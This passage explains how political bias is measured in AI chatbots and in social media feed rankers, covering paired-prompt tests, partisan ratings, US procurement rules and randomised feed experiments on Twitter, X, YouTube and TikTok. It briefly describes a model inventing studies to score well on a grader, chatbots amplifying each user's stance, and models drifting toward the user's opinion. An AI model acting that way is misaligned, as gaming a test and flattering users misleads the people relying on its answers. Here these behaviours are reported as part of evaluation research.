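A scoring rule that ignores differences in evidence can reward invention. Suppose the evidence is lopsided in 20% of an auditor's pairs. A model that describes the evidence accurately and is even-handed on all the other pairs would score 80% for even-handedness, while a model that made up studies for the weaker side could score 100%. Anthropic's rubric includes accuracy for explanations, which should discourage invention, but it still combines accuracy with the comparison between the two answers. The leading models' scores of 94% to 97% could mean that few of the pairs were lopsided, that the grader made allowances for those that were, or that the models made weak cases look stronger than they are.

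The auditor's choice of factual claims can also make an accurate model appear to lean left or right. The model will look left-wing if the test is full of claims that warming is natural, and right-wing if the test is full of claims that nuclear power kills more people than coal for the same amount of electricity, a belief more common on the left.

Auditors could deal with this by first having raters from both parties sort the pairs into disputes about values and disputes about facts. The auditors could then report even-handedness for the value disputes and accuracy for the factual ones. For persuasive essays, it may be best to compare each essay with the strongest case that the side's own supporters would make. Anthropic names a similar goal, the "Ideological Turing Test", which a model passes if it describes each side's views in a way that side would recognise and support. Under that standard,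 an essay for the weaker side can get the top score even if its evidence is weaker than the other essay's.

### Slanted questions

Paired prompts tell the model which position to argue, but many users reveal their politics only through the way they phrase a question. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) tests how models respond to such phrasing, using about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics. The five versions range from emotionally charged liberal through neutral to emotionally charged conservative. For example, a charged liberal question about the border describes its militarisation as "racist", while the charged conservative version describes an invasion.

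GPT-5 graded each answer from 0 to 1, with higher scores meaning more bias. It looked for five faults:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's political stance
- presenting a political opinion as the model's own
- covering one side when several deserve coverage
- refusing a political question without a good reason

The older models o3 and GPT-4o had worst-case bias scores of 0.138 and 0.107, and OpenAI reports that the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Even the example answers OpenAI wrote scored above zero. Bias was low on neutral and mildly slanted questions and moderate on charged ones.

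OpenAI's test and Anthropic's comparison measure different things. Suppose a chatbot tells angry liberals and angry conservatives alike that they are right. OpenAI's test would count this as bias on both sides, because the chatbot amplified each user's stance. Anthropic's comparison could rate the answers as even-handed. By the standard of a spam or moderation audit, the chatbot treats the parties equally, even though its answers are poor.

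OpenAI also found that charged liberal questions made its models less objective than charged conservative ones did. This could reflect a political lean in the models, but the questions also differ in more than their slant. Of the border questions above, one is about children seeking asylum and the other is about using the army. If the liberal questions were more provocative, a model with no lean would produce the same pattern. An auditor could rule this out by asking people from both parties to rate how charged each question is, then comparing only questions with similar ratings.

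### Ratings from both parties

Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall had 10,007 Americans make 180,126 assessments of answers from 24 models on 30 political topics, according to their abstract in Marginal Revolution's *New data on the political slant of AI models* (2025). Participants saw the answers side by side without the models' names, according to *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), a page from Westwood's research group, the Polarization Research Lab. They perceived nearly all the models as leaning left, and rated Google's models as the most neutral and OpenAI's as the most slanted. On 18 of the 30 questions, participants perceived almost every model's answer as left-leaning, the Stanford Graduate School of Business reported.

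The most useful finding is that many Democrats also saw a left-wing slant. If only Republicans had seen one, they might have been reacting to answers they disliked. Rater bias is a weaker explanation when the side with the opposite motive agrees, as it also did in the Twitter study's Republican-only ratings.

People can perceive slant in an answer that contains no error or unequal treatment. For example, people in both parties may recognise an accurate answer about warming as something Democrats would say. The researchers reduced this problem by choosing topics that mostly involve trade-offs between values, so their results apply better to questions like the voting age than to disputes about facts.

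The researchers also told the models to be neutral. The answers then expressed more ambivalence, participants found them more neutral, and Republicans became slightly more interested in using the models. A short instruction therefore changed the results even though the underlying models stayed the same.

### The same models under different rules

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have since released newer models, so the 2025 scores describe systems that fewer people now use. In June 2026 the *Washington Post* tested six more recent models with questions from Westwood, Grimmer and Hall's study. Schaul (2026), in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, describes how a reporter judged whether each answer contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* lists the share of answers with only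 left-leaning arguments:

| Model | Left-leaning arguments only |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% |
| Gab's Arya | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 43% |
| Grok 4.3 | 40% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% |

Arya comes from a right-wing social network that advertises it as having conservative principles. OpenAI and Google said they could not reproduce their models' one-sided answers.

The *Post* told every model to write no more than 30 words, at a ninth-grade reading level. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias?*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, repeats the test and removes these conditions one at a time. The first row below shows the *Post*'s figures. The repeat gave similar figures, including 38% for Claude.

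| Conditions | GPT-5.5, left only | Claude Opus 4.8, left only |
|---|---|---|
| *Post*'s original test | 80.0% | 43.3% |
| No word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
| No system prompt at all | 34.0% | 9.3% |
| No system prompt or fringe questions | 15.8% | 0% |

The last row includes only questions on which at least 30% of Democrats favour the left-leaning answer and at least 30% of Republicans favour the right-leaning one. This excludes, for example, the question of whether the United States should conquer territory for resources. Under the *Post*'s scoring, a model that argued only against conquest counted as one-sided, and Gemini earned credit for balance by offering arguments for conquest.

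The fall from 80% to 15.8% shows how much of the *Post*'s headline figure came from the test's conditions, but it does not show that GPT-5.5 is neutral. A model can describe both sides and still favour one every time, so *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias?* also scores the answers in the last row more strictly. It finds at least some preference for the left in 72.6% of GPT-5.5's answers and 29.5% of Claude's. Only 10.5% of GPT-5.5's answers were solidly left-wing rather than slightly left of centre.

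The figure for the same GPT-5.5 answers can therefore be 16% if bias means leaving out the right's arguments, or 73% if it means preferring the left's. But GPT-5.5 leaned further left than Claude under every set of conditions and both kinds of scoring, so this sort of audit is more trustworthy for comparing models on the same questions than for measuring how biased any one model is.

Even the ranking of models can change with the task. Google's models did best with the public in 2025, with Anthropic's grader and with the *Post*. But in a 2026 test by Vetto, which publishes evaluations of AI models, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro came last with a pass rate of 30%, and Grok 4.3 came first with 72%. Vetto's simulated users had varied political views and kept pressing the model throughout a conversation. The most common failure was drifting towards the user's opinion. Gemini may be good at setting out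 both sides of a question but poor at holding its position in an argument, which a test with one question and one answer cannot measure.

### Which questions do people really ask?

An overall score is an average, so it depends on how much weight each kind of question gets:

overall rate = sum over kinds of question of (share of questions × rate of biased answers)

Suppose a chatbot gives uneven answers to 40% of requests about immigration and 2% of requests about zoning. An auditor who tests both topics equally will report a rate of 21%. But if users ask about immigration nine times as often as zoning, about 36% of their requests will get uneven answers. Anthropic gave every pair of prompts equal weight and acknowledges that an ideal test might weight topics by their importance to the public. The templates in IssueBench come from real requests, but Röttger and colleagues did not weight the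 issues by how often people raised them.

OpenAI applied its grader to a sample of real ChatGPT traffic and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all answers showed signs of political bias. That total includes answers to nonpolitical requests, such as those for recipes or code. If 1% of requests are political, fewer than 1% of political answers showed signs of bias. If only 0.1% are political, the rate could be as high as 10%. Because the same overall rate is possible in both cases, a company should also publish the rate among political conversations.

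Weighting by use can underweight a question that few people ask in most months but that may matter a great deal in the week before an election. Auditors could report results by topic and let readers apply their own weights.

### What the US government asks vendors to show

These choices now affect government contracts. On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which sets two conditions for language models that federal agencies buy. *Truth-seeking* means a model should answer factual questions accurately and acknowledge uncertainty. *Ideological neutrality* means it should be a nonpartisan tool, and developers "shall not intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. Harper (2026) notes in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* that the order gives diversity,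 equity and inclusion (DEI) as an example of an ideological dogma.

The White House budget office explained in December 2025 how agencies should apply the order. Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, requires them to ask every vendor for four things:

- a policy on acceptable use
- a summary document about the model, system or data
- guidance for users
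- a way for users to report answers that break the principles

Under the memo, an agency that wants more assurance can also ask for the instructions in the system prompt and the results of bias tests, such as tests that use paired prompts on political topics. The memo advises agencies not to demand sensitive technical data such as the model's weights. Agencies should make the requirements a condition of payment, so that they can end the contract if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. The memo expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

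The memo specifies neither a passing score nor the questions. GPT-5.5's range from 80% to 15.8% suggests that a vendor could run a fair test on gentle questions and report an excellent result. A paired-prompt score also cannot establish whether a developer "intentionally" encoded a political lean, because a model can acquire one from its training data without anyone intending it.

The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, a May 2026 letter to its contracting officers, goes further because its contract clause forbids a system to "systematically favor or disfavor" any party, ideology or viewpoint by default, whatever the developer intended. The clause requires contractors to test for this, with paired prompts where feasible, and to fix any material bias at their own expense. It describes the questions as "Contractor provided,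 government approved Government-defined test suites", so it is unclear who is supposed to write them.

The clause also requires factual accuracy, which can conflict with its requirement not to disadvantage any viewpoint. On a literal reading, an accurate default answer about the cause of global warming violates that requirement. Giving accuracy priority on factual questions would resolve the conflict, but the clause doesn't rank the two requirements.

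The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchases for many agencies, has loosened its contract clause on AI. The March 2026 draft named DEI as a dogma that AI systems must not favour, and could have made contractors pay for removing a system that broke its rules, according to Fox Rothschild's *What GSA’s New Draft AI Procurement Clause Could Mean* (2026). After two rounds of public comment, the GSA issued a version that became mandatory for new contracts on 19 October 2026, while formal rulemaking continued. Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*, reports that this version drops most references to "unbiased AI principles" and calls for "reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity. Contractors must still supply their testing methods on request.

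The GSA also kept the right to test models for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told Will that ideological content "could mean very different things to different people". Her objection is fair, since the same 95 answers from GPT-5.5 looked mostly balanced under one definition and mostly left-leaning under another.

The Pentagon issued its own guidance on 20 October 2026. Harper reports that the department must comply with the White House's directives, but that each part of it can adapt the template language to its own purchases. Two offices could therefore ask the same vendor for different evidence about the same model.

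## What can experiments on social media feeds separate?

Auditors have less control over the inputs to a social media feed than over the questions they ask a chatbot. A user's feed depends on what other people post, what the user chooses to follow, watch and reply to, and the *ranker* (the software that selects and orders the posts). A conservative's feed may be full of conservative posts because that person chose to follow conservatives.

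These inputs also influence one another. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that people gradually change what they post as they learn which messages the ranking spreads. If outraged posts do well, for example, politicians will write more of them.

Researchers have used three kinds of experiment to separate the ranking algorithm's effect from the effects of what users do. Some experiments randomly assign users to a ranked or an unranked feed. Others use bots that copy a real person's history and then follow fixed rules, and a third kind uses new accounts with opposite partisan histories.

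### Twitter's randomised timelines

When Twitter introduced its ranked home timeline in 2016, it kept a random 1% of users on the old chronological one, which showed posts from the accounts they followed, newest first. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Belli and colleagues, 2021) compared this control group, which included nearly 2 million daily active accounts, with a random 4% of users who had the ranked timeline. The comparison covered tweets between April and August 2020 from 3,634 accounts belonging to national legislators in seven countries.

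They counted a user as reached if at least half of a tweet stayed on the screen for half a second. Leaving out a small correction for tiny numbers, their measure for a party on a given day is:

amplification = (share of ranked users reached / share of chronological users reached − 1) × 100%

Amplification of 0% means that ranking did not change a party's reach, and 100% means that ranking doubled it. In Canada, amplification was 43% for the Liberals and 167% for the Conservatives. In the United Kingdom, it was 112% for Labour and 176% for the Conservatives. The main right-wing party also gained significantly more than the main left-wing party in the United States, Japan, France and Spain, but the difference in Germany was not statistically significant. Far-left and far-right parties generally gained less than moderate ones.

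Users were assigned to timelines at random, so the two groups should have had similar politics and habits at the start. This makes the experiment strong evidence that ranking helped the mainstream right more than the mainstream left in those countries, at least by this measure.

The measure has a ceiling, though, so parties with a large existing audience have less room to gain. A party that already reaches 40% of chronological users cannot have an amplification above 150%, because at 150% it would reach everyone. This might matter in Canada, where the Liberals were in government, although the results were similar when Huszár and colleagues left out top government officials.

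When the researchers calculated amplification for each politician separately, they found no significant association with party. This is compatible with the party figures because a party's reach counts each user once, however many of its politicians that user sees. For example, two politicians from party A might reach the same 100 people on the chronological timeline, while ranking takes each of them to 200 people, with no overlap between the two audiences. Each politician's amplification is 100%, but the party's reach grows from 100 to 400, an amplification of 300%. If party B's two politicians already had separate audiences of 100 and ranking doubled both, still without overlap, the party's reach would grow from 200 to 400, an amplification of 100%. It would be accurate to say either that the ranker favours party A or that it amplifies every politician equally.

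### Why random assignment does not explain the gap

Twitter's ranking relied partly on models that predicted whether a user would like, retweet or reply to a tweet. A hypothetical ranker might double the views of posts likely to provoke replies and leave other posts' views unchanged. If 80% of party A's posts and 30% of party B's are likely to provoke replies, this ranker adds 80% to A's views and 30% to B's. A ranker that used only the author's party, and raised views by 80% for A's posts and 30% for B's, would produce the same totals.

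Randomly assigning users to timelines cannot distinguish these two rankers, because it turns the whole ranker on or off. The experiment measures the ranker's total effect on each side's reach, not the direct effect of affiliation. Huszár and colleagues therefore leave the cause open, but suggest that parties' different strategies on Twitter might explain the gap.

People with chronological timelines still saw tweets that users with ranked timelines had found and shared, which probably made the two groups look more alike than they would have been in isolation. The chronological timeline is only one possible baseline, and it favours accounts that post often. An account can therefore lose reach under ranking just because it loses that advantage.

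*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023) compared Twitter's ranked and chronological timelines for the same users and found that news outlets were much more dominant in the chronological one. The ranker amplified Elon Musk, Twitter's new owner, far more than any other account. This is a reason to suspect special treatment, which Musk had denied, but a ranker that did not take ownership into account would also favor an owner who draws a very large number of replies.

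### What X's feed promoted in 2023

The 2020 results come from an older system under a previous owner. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment run on X in the summer of 2023 without the company's help. The researchers paid American users to keep either the ranked or the chronological feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the study. Some participants also installed a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts they would see in each feed.

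| Share of posts | Chronological feed | Ranked feed |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative content | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| Liberal content | 32.0% | 33.0% |
| Liberal news outlets | 8.5% | 3.7% |
| Conservative news outlets | 3.2% | 1.3% |
| Liberal activists | 12.9% | 16.1% |
| Conservative activists | 8.4% | 11.0% |

After accounting for differences between users, Gauthier and colleagues estimate that ranking raised the share of conservative content by 2.9 percentage points and the share of liberal content by 1.0. Someone who looked only at the ranked feed would have found nearly twice as much liberal as conservative content and might have concluded that X favoured liberals.

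Liberal and conservative news outlets each lost somewhat more than half of their share under ranking. Liberal outlets started with a larger share, so they lost 4.8 percentage points, while conservative outlets lost about 1.9. A general demotion of news could therefore explain some of the feed's conservative tilt. Engagement could also explain some of it, because posts in the ranked feed had more likes on average (13,212 compared with 2,781). The experiment does not separate these causes from a preference for conservative posts.

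An earlier experiment, *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality* (2024), also found that the ranked timeline on Twitter/X contained less news, and that this news was less extreme and less closely aligned with the user's own politics. A ranker can therefore help one side overall without moving every user further in the direction they already lean.

Gauthier and colleagues' most useful finding for auditors is that switching to the ranked feed changed which accounts users chose to follow. Among people who started with the chronological feed, 11.7% of those who switched followed conservative accounts at the end, compared with 8.0% of those who did not. Those who switched also became more conservative on several questions. For example, the share who considered the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable rose by 5.5 points. Their party loyalties did not change. Switching from the ranked feed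 to the chronological one had no comparable effect, perhaps because people kept following the accounts they had found through the ranked feed.

Ranking therefore partly determines which accounts a user follows, so holding those accounts fixed would hide some of the ranker's effect. The chronological feed is an imperfect baseline for the same reason. About three-quarters of the participants had been using the ranked feed before the experiment, so their chronological feeds probably included accounts they had discovered through it. Twitter's original control group was better in this respect because its members had never had a ranked home timeline, although Twitter still suggested accounts for them to follow.

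### Bots that start with a real person's history

Counting clicks on recommendations is a poor way to measure a recommender's influence. *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data* (2015) gives the example of someone shopping for winter gloves on Amazon who clicks on a recommended hat. The shopper may have already wanted a hat and would have searched for one without the recommendation.

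To deal with this problem on YouTube, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, began with the browsing records of real Americans. They selected 125 viewing histories, 32 from people who watched mostly centrist news and 93 from people who watched far-right channels. For each history, four bots with their own YouTube accounts watched the same 60 videos in the same order, so that YouTube had the same evidence about all four. Then their paths split:

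- one bot watched the next 60 videos that the real person had watched
- one always chose the first video in the sidebar
- one chose at random from the top 30 videos in the sidebar
- one chose at random from the top 15 videos on the homepage

The researchers gave each video a partisan score based on its channel, and defined the user's preference as:

preference = score of the real person's path − score of the rule-following bot's path

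The result was positive for all three rules, which means that, on average, people watched more partisan videos than a bot that took whatever YouTube recommended. The difference was small for centrists and grew with the number of far-right videos in a person's history. A separate experiment with far-left viewers gave similar results.

The researchers also tested how fast YouTube's recommendations adapt. After a bot with a far-right history switched to a centrist's viewing, far-right videos essentially disappeared from its sidebar within 30 to 40 videos. A few still appeared on its homepage after 90 videos.

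This is good evidence against the idea that YouTube in 2023 pushed passive viewers towards the extremes. The comparison with bots separates the effect of choosing among recommendations from the effect of following them blindly. It is weaker evidence about what people would watch without a recommender, because the real people also saw recommendations. Suppose 10% of the videos in a sidebar are far-right, and a viewer picks them so often that they make up 60% of what the viewer watches. A bot choosing at random would watch 10%, so the design would attribute the other 50 points to preference. But if the same viewer would have found only enough far-right videos to make up 20% without recommendations, the sidebar made 40 of those points possible.

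The study compares each person with bots that share that person's history, so it does not test whether YouTube treats the left and right equally. That test would have to compare the recommender's effects on left- and right-wing viewers with equally partisan habits. The results apply only to YouTube after 2019, when the company changed its recommendations to reduce what it called borderline content. Hosseinmardi and colleagues note that nobody outside the company can recreate the earlier system.

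### New accounts with opposite histories on TikTok

TikTok suits a different design because the company's algorithm selects nearly every video in a user's "For You" feed. In *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* (2026), Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues used bots to create Democratic or Republican viewing histories on new accounts. An earlier version, *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race* (2025), describes the procedure. Each bot appeared to be in New York, Texas or Georgia. It watched up to 400 videos from one side in a day, then spent six days watching whatever TikTok recommended. The researchers paired Democratic and Republican bots from the same state and week and compared equal numbers of recommendations. Of 567 runs over 27 weeks, 323 met their criteria, which excluded accounts that TikTok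 had shut down, among others.

Republican accounts received about 11.5% more content from their own side than Democratic accounts did, and Democratic accounts received about 7.5% more from the opposing side, according to PsyPost's *TikTok disproportionately served anti-Democratic videos during the 2024 election, study finds*. Ibrahim told PsyPost that the skew came from anti-Democratic videos TikTok showed Democratic accounts.

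These comparisons remove the choices of a real account owner, but a neutral recommender could still produce the same pattern. For example, it might fill 60% of every political feed with videos from the user's own side and draw the other 40% from a common pool in which 70% of videos are Republican. Republican accounts would then get 88% of their videos from their own side and 12% from the other, while Democratic accounts would get 72% and 28%. The difference would come from the mix of videos in the pool, since the recommender applies the same rule to both groups.

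Ibrahim and colleagues took this possibility seriously. They simulated recommenders that pick videos in proportion to their popularity:

chance of picking a video = its engagement / total engagement of all the videos

The researchers ran 48 simulations, combining 16 measures of engagement, including likes, shares, comments and the channel's followers, with three ways of treating a video's age. None came close to the real skew, in which the Republican share of partisan recommendations exceeded the Democratic share by roughly 20 percentage points, and most favoured Democrats. The researchers also checked whether Democrats commented on Republican videos more than Republicans did on Democratic ones, and found no sign of it.

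So visible popularity looks like a poor explanation. But the researchers could not see TikTok's private data, such as how long people watch a video before swiping away, and a recommender may rely heavily on such data. The comment check is also limited, because it classified comments by what they expressed, and nearly half of those on Republican videos were neutral. It would miss Democrats who left neutral comments or who watched in irritation without commenting.

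Like counts are an awkward control because a video that TikTok recommends to more people collects more likes. McSweeney (2026) found in *TikToking To Voters?* that Trump's campaign videos consistently got more engagement than Kamala Harris's. That could be because his videos were more engaging, because TikTok promoted them more, or both. But if TikTok had boosted Republican videos, controlling for likes should have hidden some of the skew, which makes the results of the 48 simulations more convincing.

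It is harder to tell whether the two histories were equivalent. The biggest Democratic channels in the data included late-night talk shows and mainstream news, while the biggest Republican ones included more independent influencers. TikTok might reasonably treat an evening of Jimmy Kimmel clips as a sign of interest in comedy, and recommend less partisan material than it would after an evening of Charlie Kirk. The accounts would then differ in how political they seemed as well as in which party they seemed to support.

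*Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (2026) tried to match the histories more closely, giving each side one candidate, two cable news outlets, one independent outlet and one influencer. But Ben Shapiro, the influencer on the right, had 2.7 million followers, while David Pakman, the influencer on the left, had about 856,000.

The TikTok researchers could also classify only the videos with English transcripts, about 23% of the unique videos recommended, although a check suggested that the rest had a similar partisan mix. They had to stop on 11 November 2024 because TikTok had become better at detecting bots. *Auditing TikTok’s Algorithm During the Most Consequential Election of Our Lives* reports that the same researchers' earlier audit of YouTube found a skew to the left, which makes it less likely that their general method always produces a Republican skew.

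### Posts that people argue with

A newer study of X suggests how a ranker could send hostile videos or posts to one side without any political rule. It compared the ranked and chronological feeds of 715 American users with their answers to a questionnaire about personal values, according to *斯坦福大学研究* (IT之家, 2026), a Chinese technology news report. X's ranker favoured posts that conflicted with the user's values. *Social media algorithms on X promote content that conflicts with your values* (Petrova, 2026) reports that this is probably because people reply to posts they dislike, and that left-leaning users were affected more.

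If Democrats on TikTok similarly stop scrolling to watch videos attacking their party, a recommender that learns from them would show such videos to new accounts with Democratic histories, even though the bots never argued with anyone. This is a guess about a different platform, but it fits the finding that anti-Democratic videos drove the skew. Such viewing would be hard to detect from public likes and comments.

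Other recent evidence on X is consistent with Gauthier and colleagues' experiment. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) cites an audit in which Ye, Luceri and Ferrara ran 120 bot accounts during the 2024 presidential race. Right-leaning accounts benefited most when X showed posts to people who did not follow the author.

All of these figures may already be out of date. In July 2026 X said it had fixed a fault in its recommendations that may have filled feeds with posts from accounts users did not follow, according to MediaPost's *X* (2026). Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, said that after the study of users' values came out, the company changed the ranker and cut such "rage bait" by a factor of about ten. Nobody seems to have published a comparable test of the new version.

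### Randomising the signal inside the ranker

An auditor who wants to find out why a ranker favours one side would have to change one of its inputs at a time and keep the posts and the audience the same. Each time someone opens the app, the ranker scores a set of candidate posts for that person. The auditor could save that set, change one input, and score the same posts again for the same person.

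Two inputs matter most here. One is any signal of the author's politics, which the auditor could hide or swap at random. The other is predicted engagement, which the auditor could replace with a value drawn at random from both parties' posts, so that neither side has an advantage. Trying every combination might give results like these, with invented figures for how much more often A's posts reach the top of the feed than B's:

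| | Political signal left in | Political signal hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Real engagement predictions | 20 points | 15 points |
| Randomly drawn predictions | 8 points | 3 points |

In this example, the political signal contributes 5 points and predicted engagement contributes 12. The remaining 3 points must come from something else, such as how recent the posts are. In a real ranker, the inputs may interact, and how much each contributes would then depend on how the other is set.

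A ranker can learn an author's politics from the account number and the record of who responds to that author, so deleting a field called "party" would not remove that information. The auditor would also have to swap the account numbers and response records between authors who have a similar history with the viewer. Otherwise, the swap would also change how well the viewer knows the author.

The ranker's predictions also need to be checked against how people actually respond. Suppose the ranker predicts that 10% of viewers will reply to A's posts and 5% to B's, but when the platform shows both to randomly chosen people, 5% reply to each. A's advantage would then be an error in the ranker. If the replies matched the predictions, the advantage would reflect how people respond to the posts, and the dispute would be about whether replies should count in the ranking.

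Rescoring saved posts affects no users, but it cannot show what happens after people see a different feed, follow new accounts and change what they write. To measure this, the platform would have to use the altered rankings for a small random share of users over several weeks. Even then, the experiment would miss some effects, because sharing would spread them to everyone else, as it did in Twitter's experiment.

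An outside auditor would need the candidate posts before ranking, the inputs for each post, the version of the trained model that was running, and any rules that adjust its scores afterwards. Source code alone would not be enough, because a trained model's behaviour depends on what it learned from data. The live test would also require permission to change real feeds.

Companies rarely give outsiders anything close to this. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026) describes recommenders as largely closed to external inspection, which is why auditors rely on bots and volunteers. It adds that these auditors' tests can serve as an independent check on the audit reports that large platforms must produce under the European Union's Digital Services Act. Huszár and colleagues had much better access because they worked with Twitter from the inside, but the company's policy, legal and communications staff had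 to approve the paper before submission. They say that no reviewer asked for changes and that, as far as they knew, Twitter had never blocked a paper. An outside team would still need the right to publish its results as well as the access to produce them.
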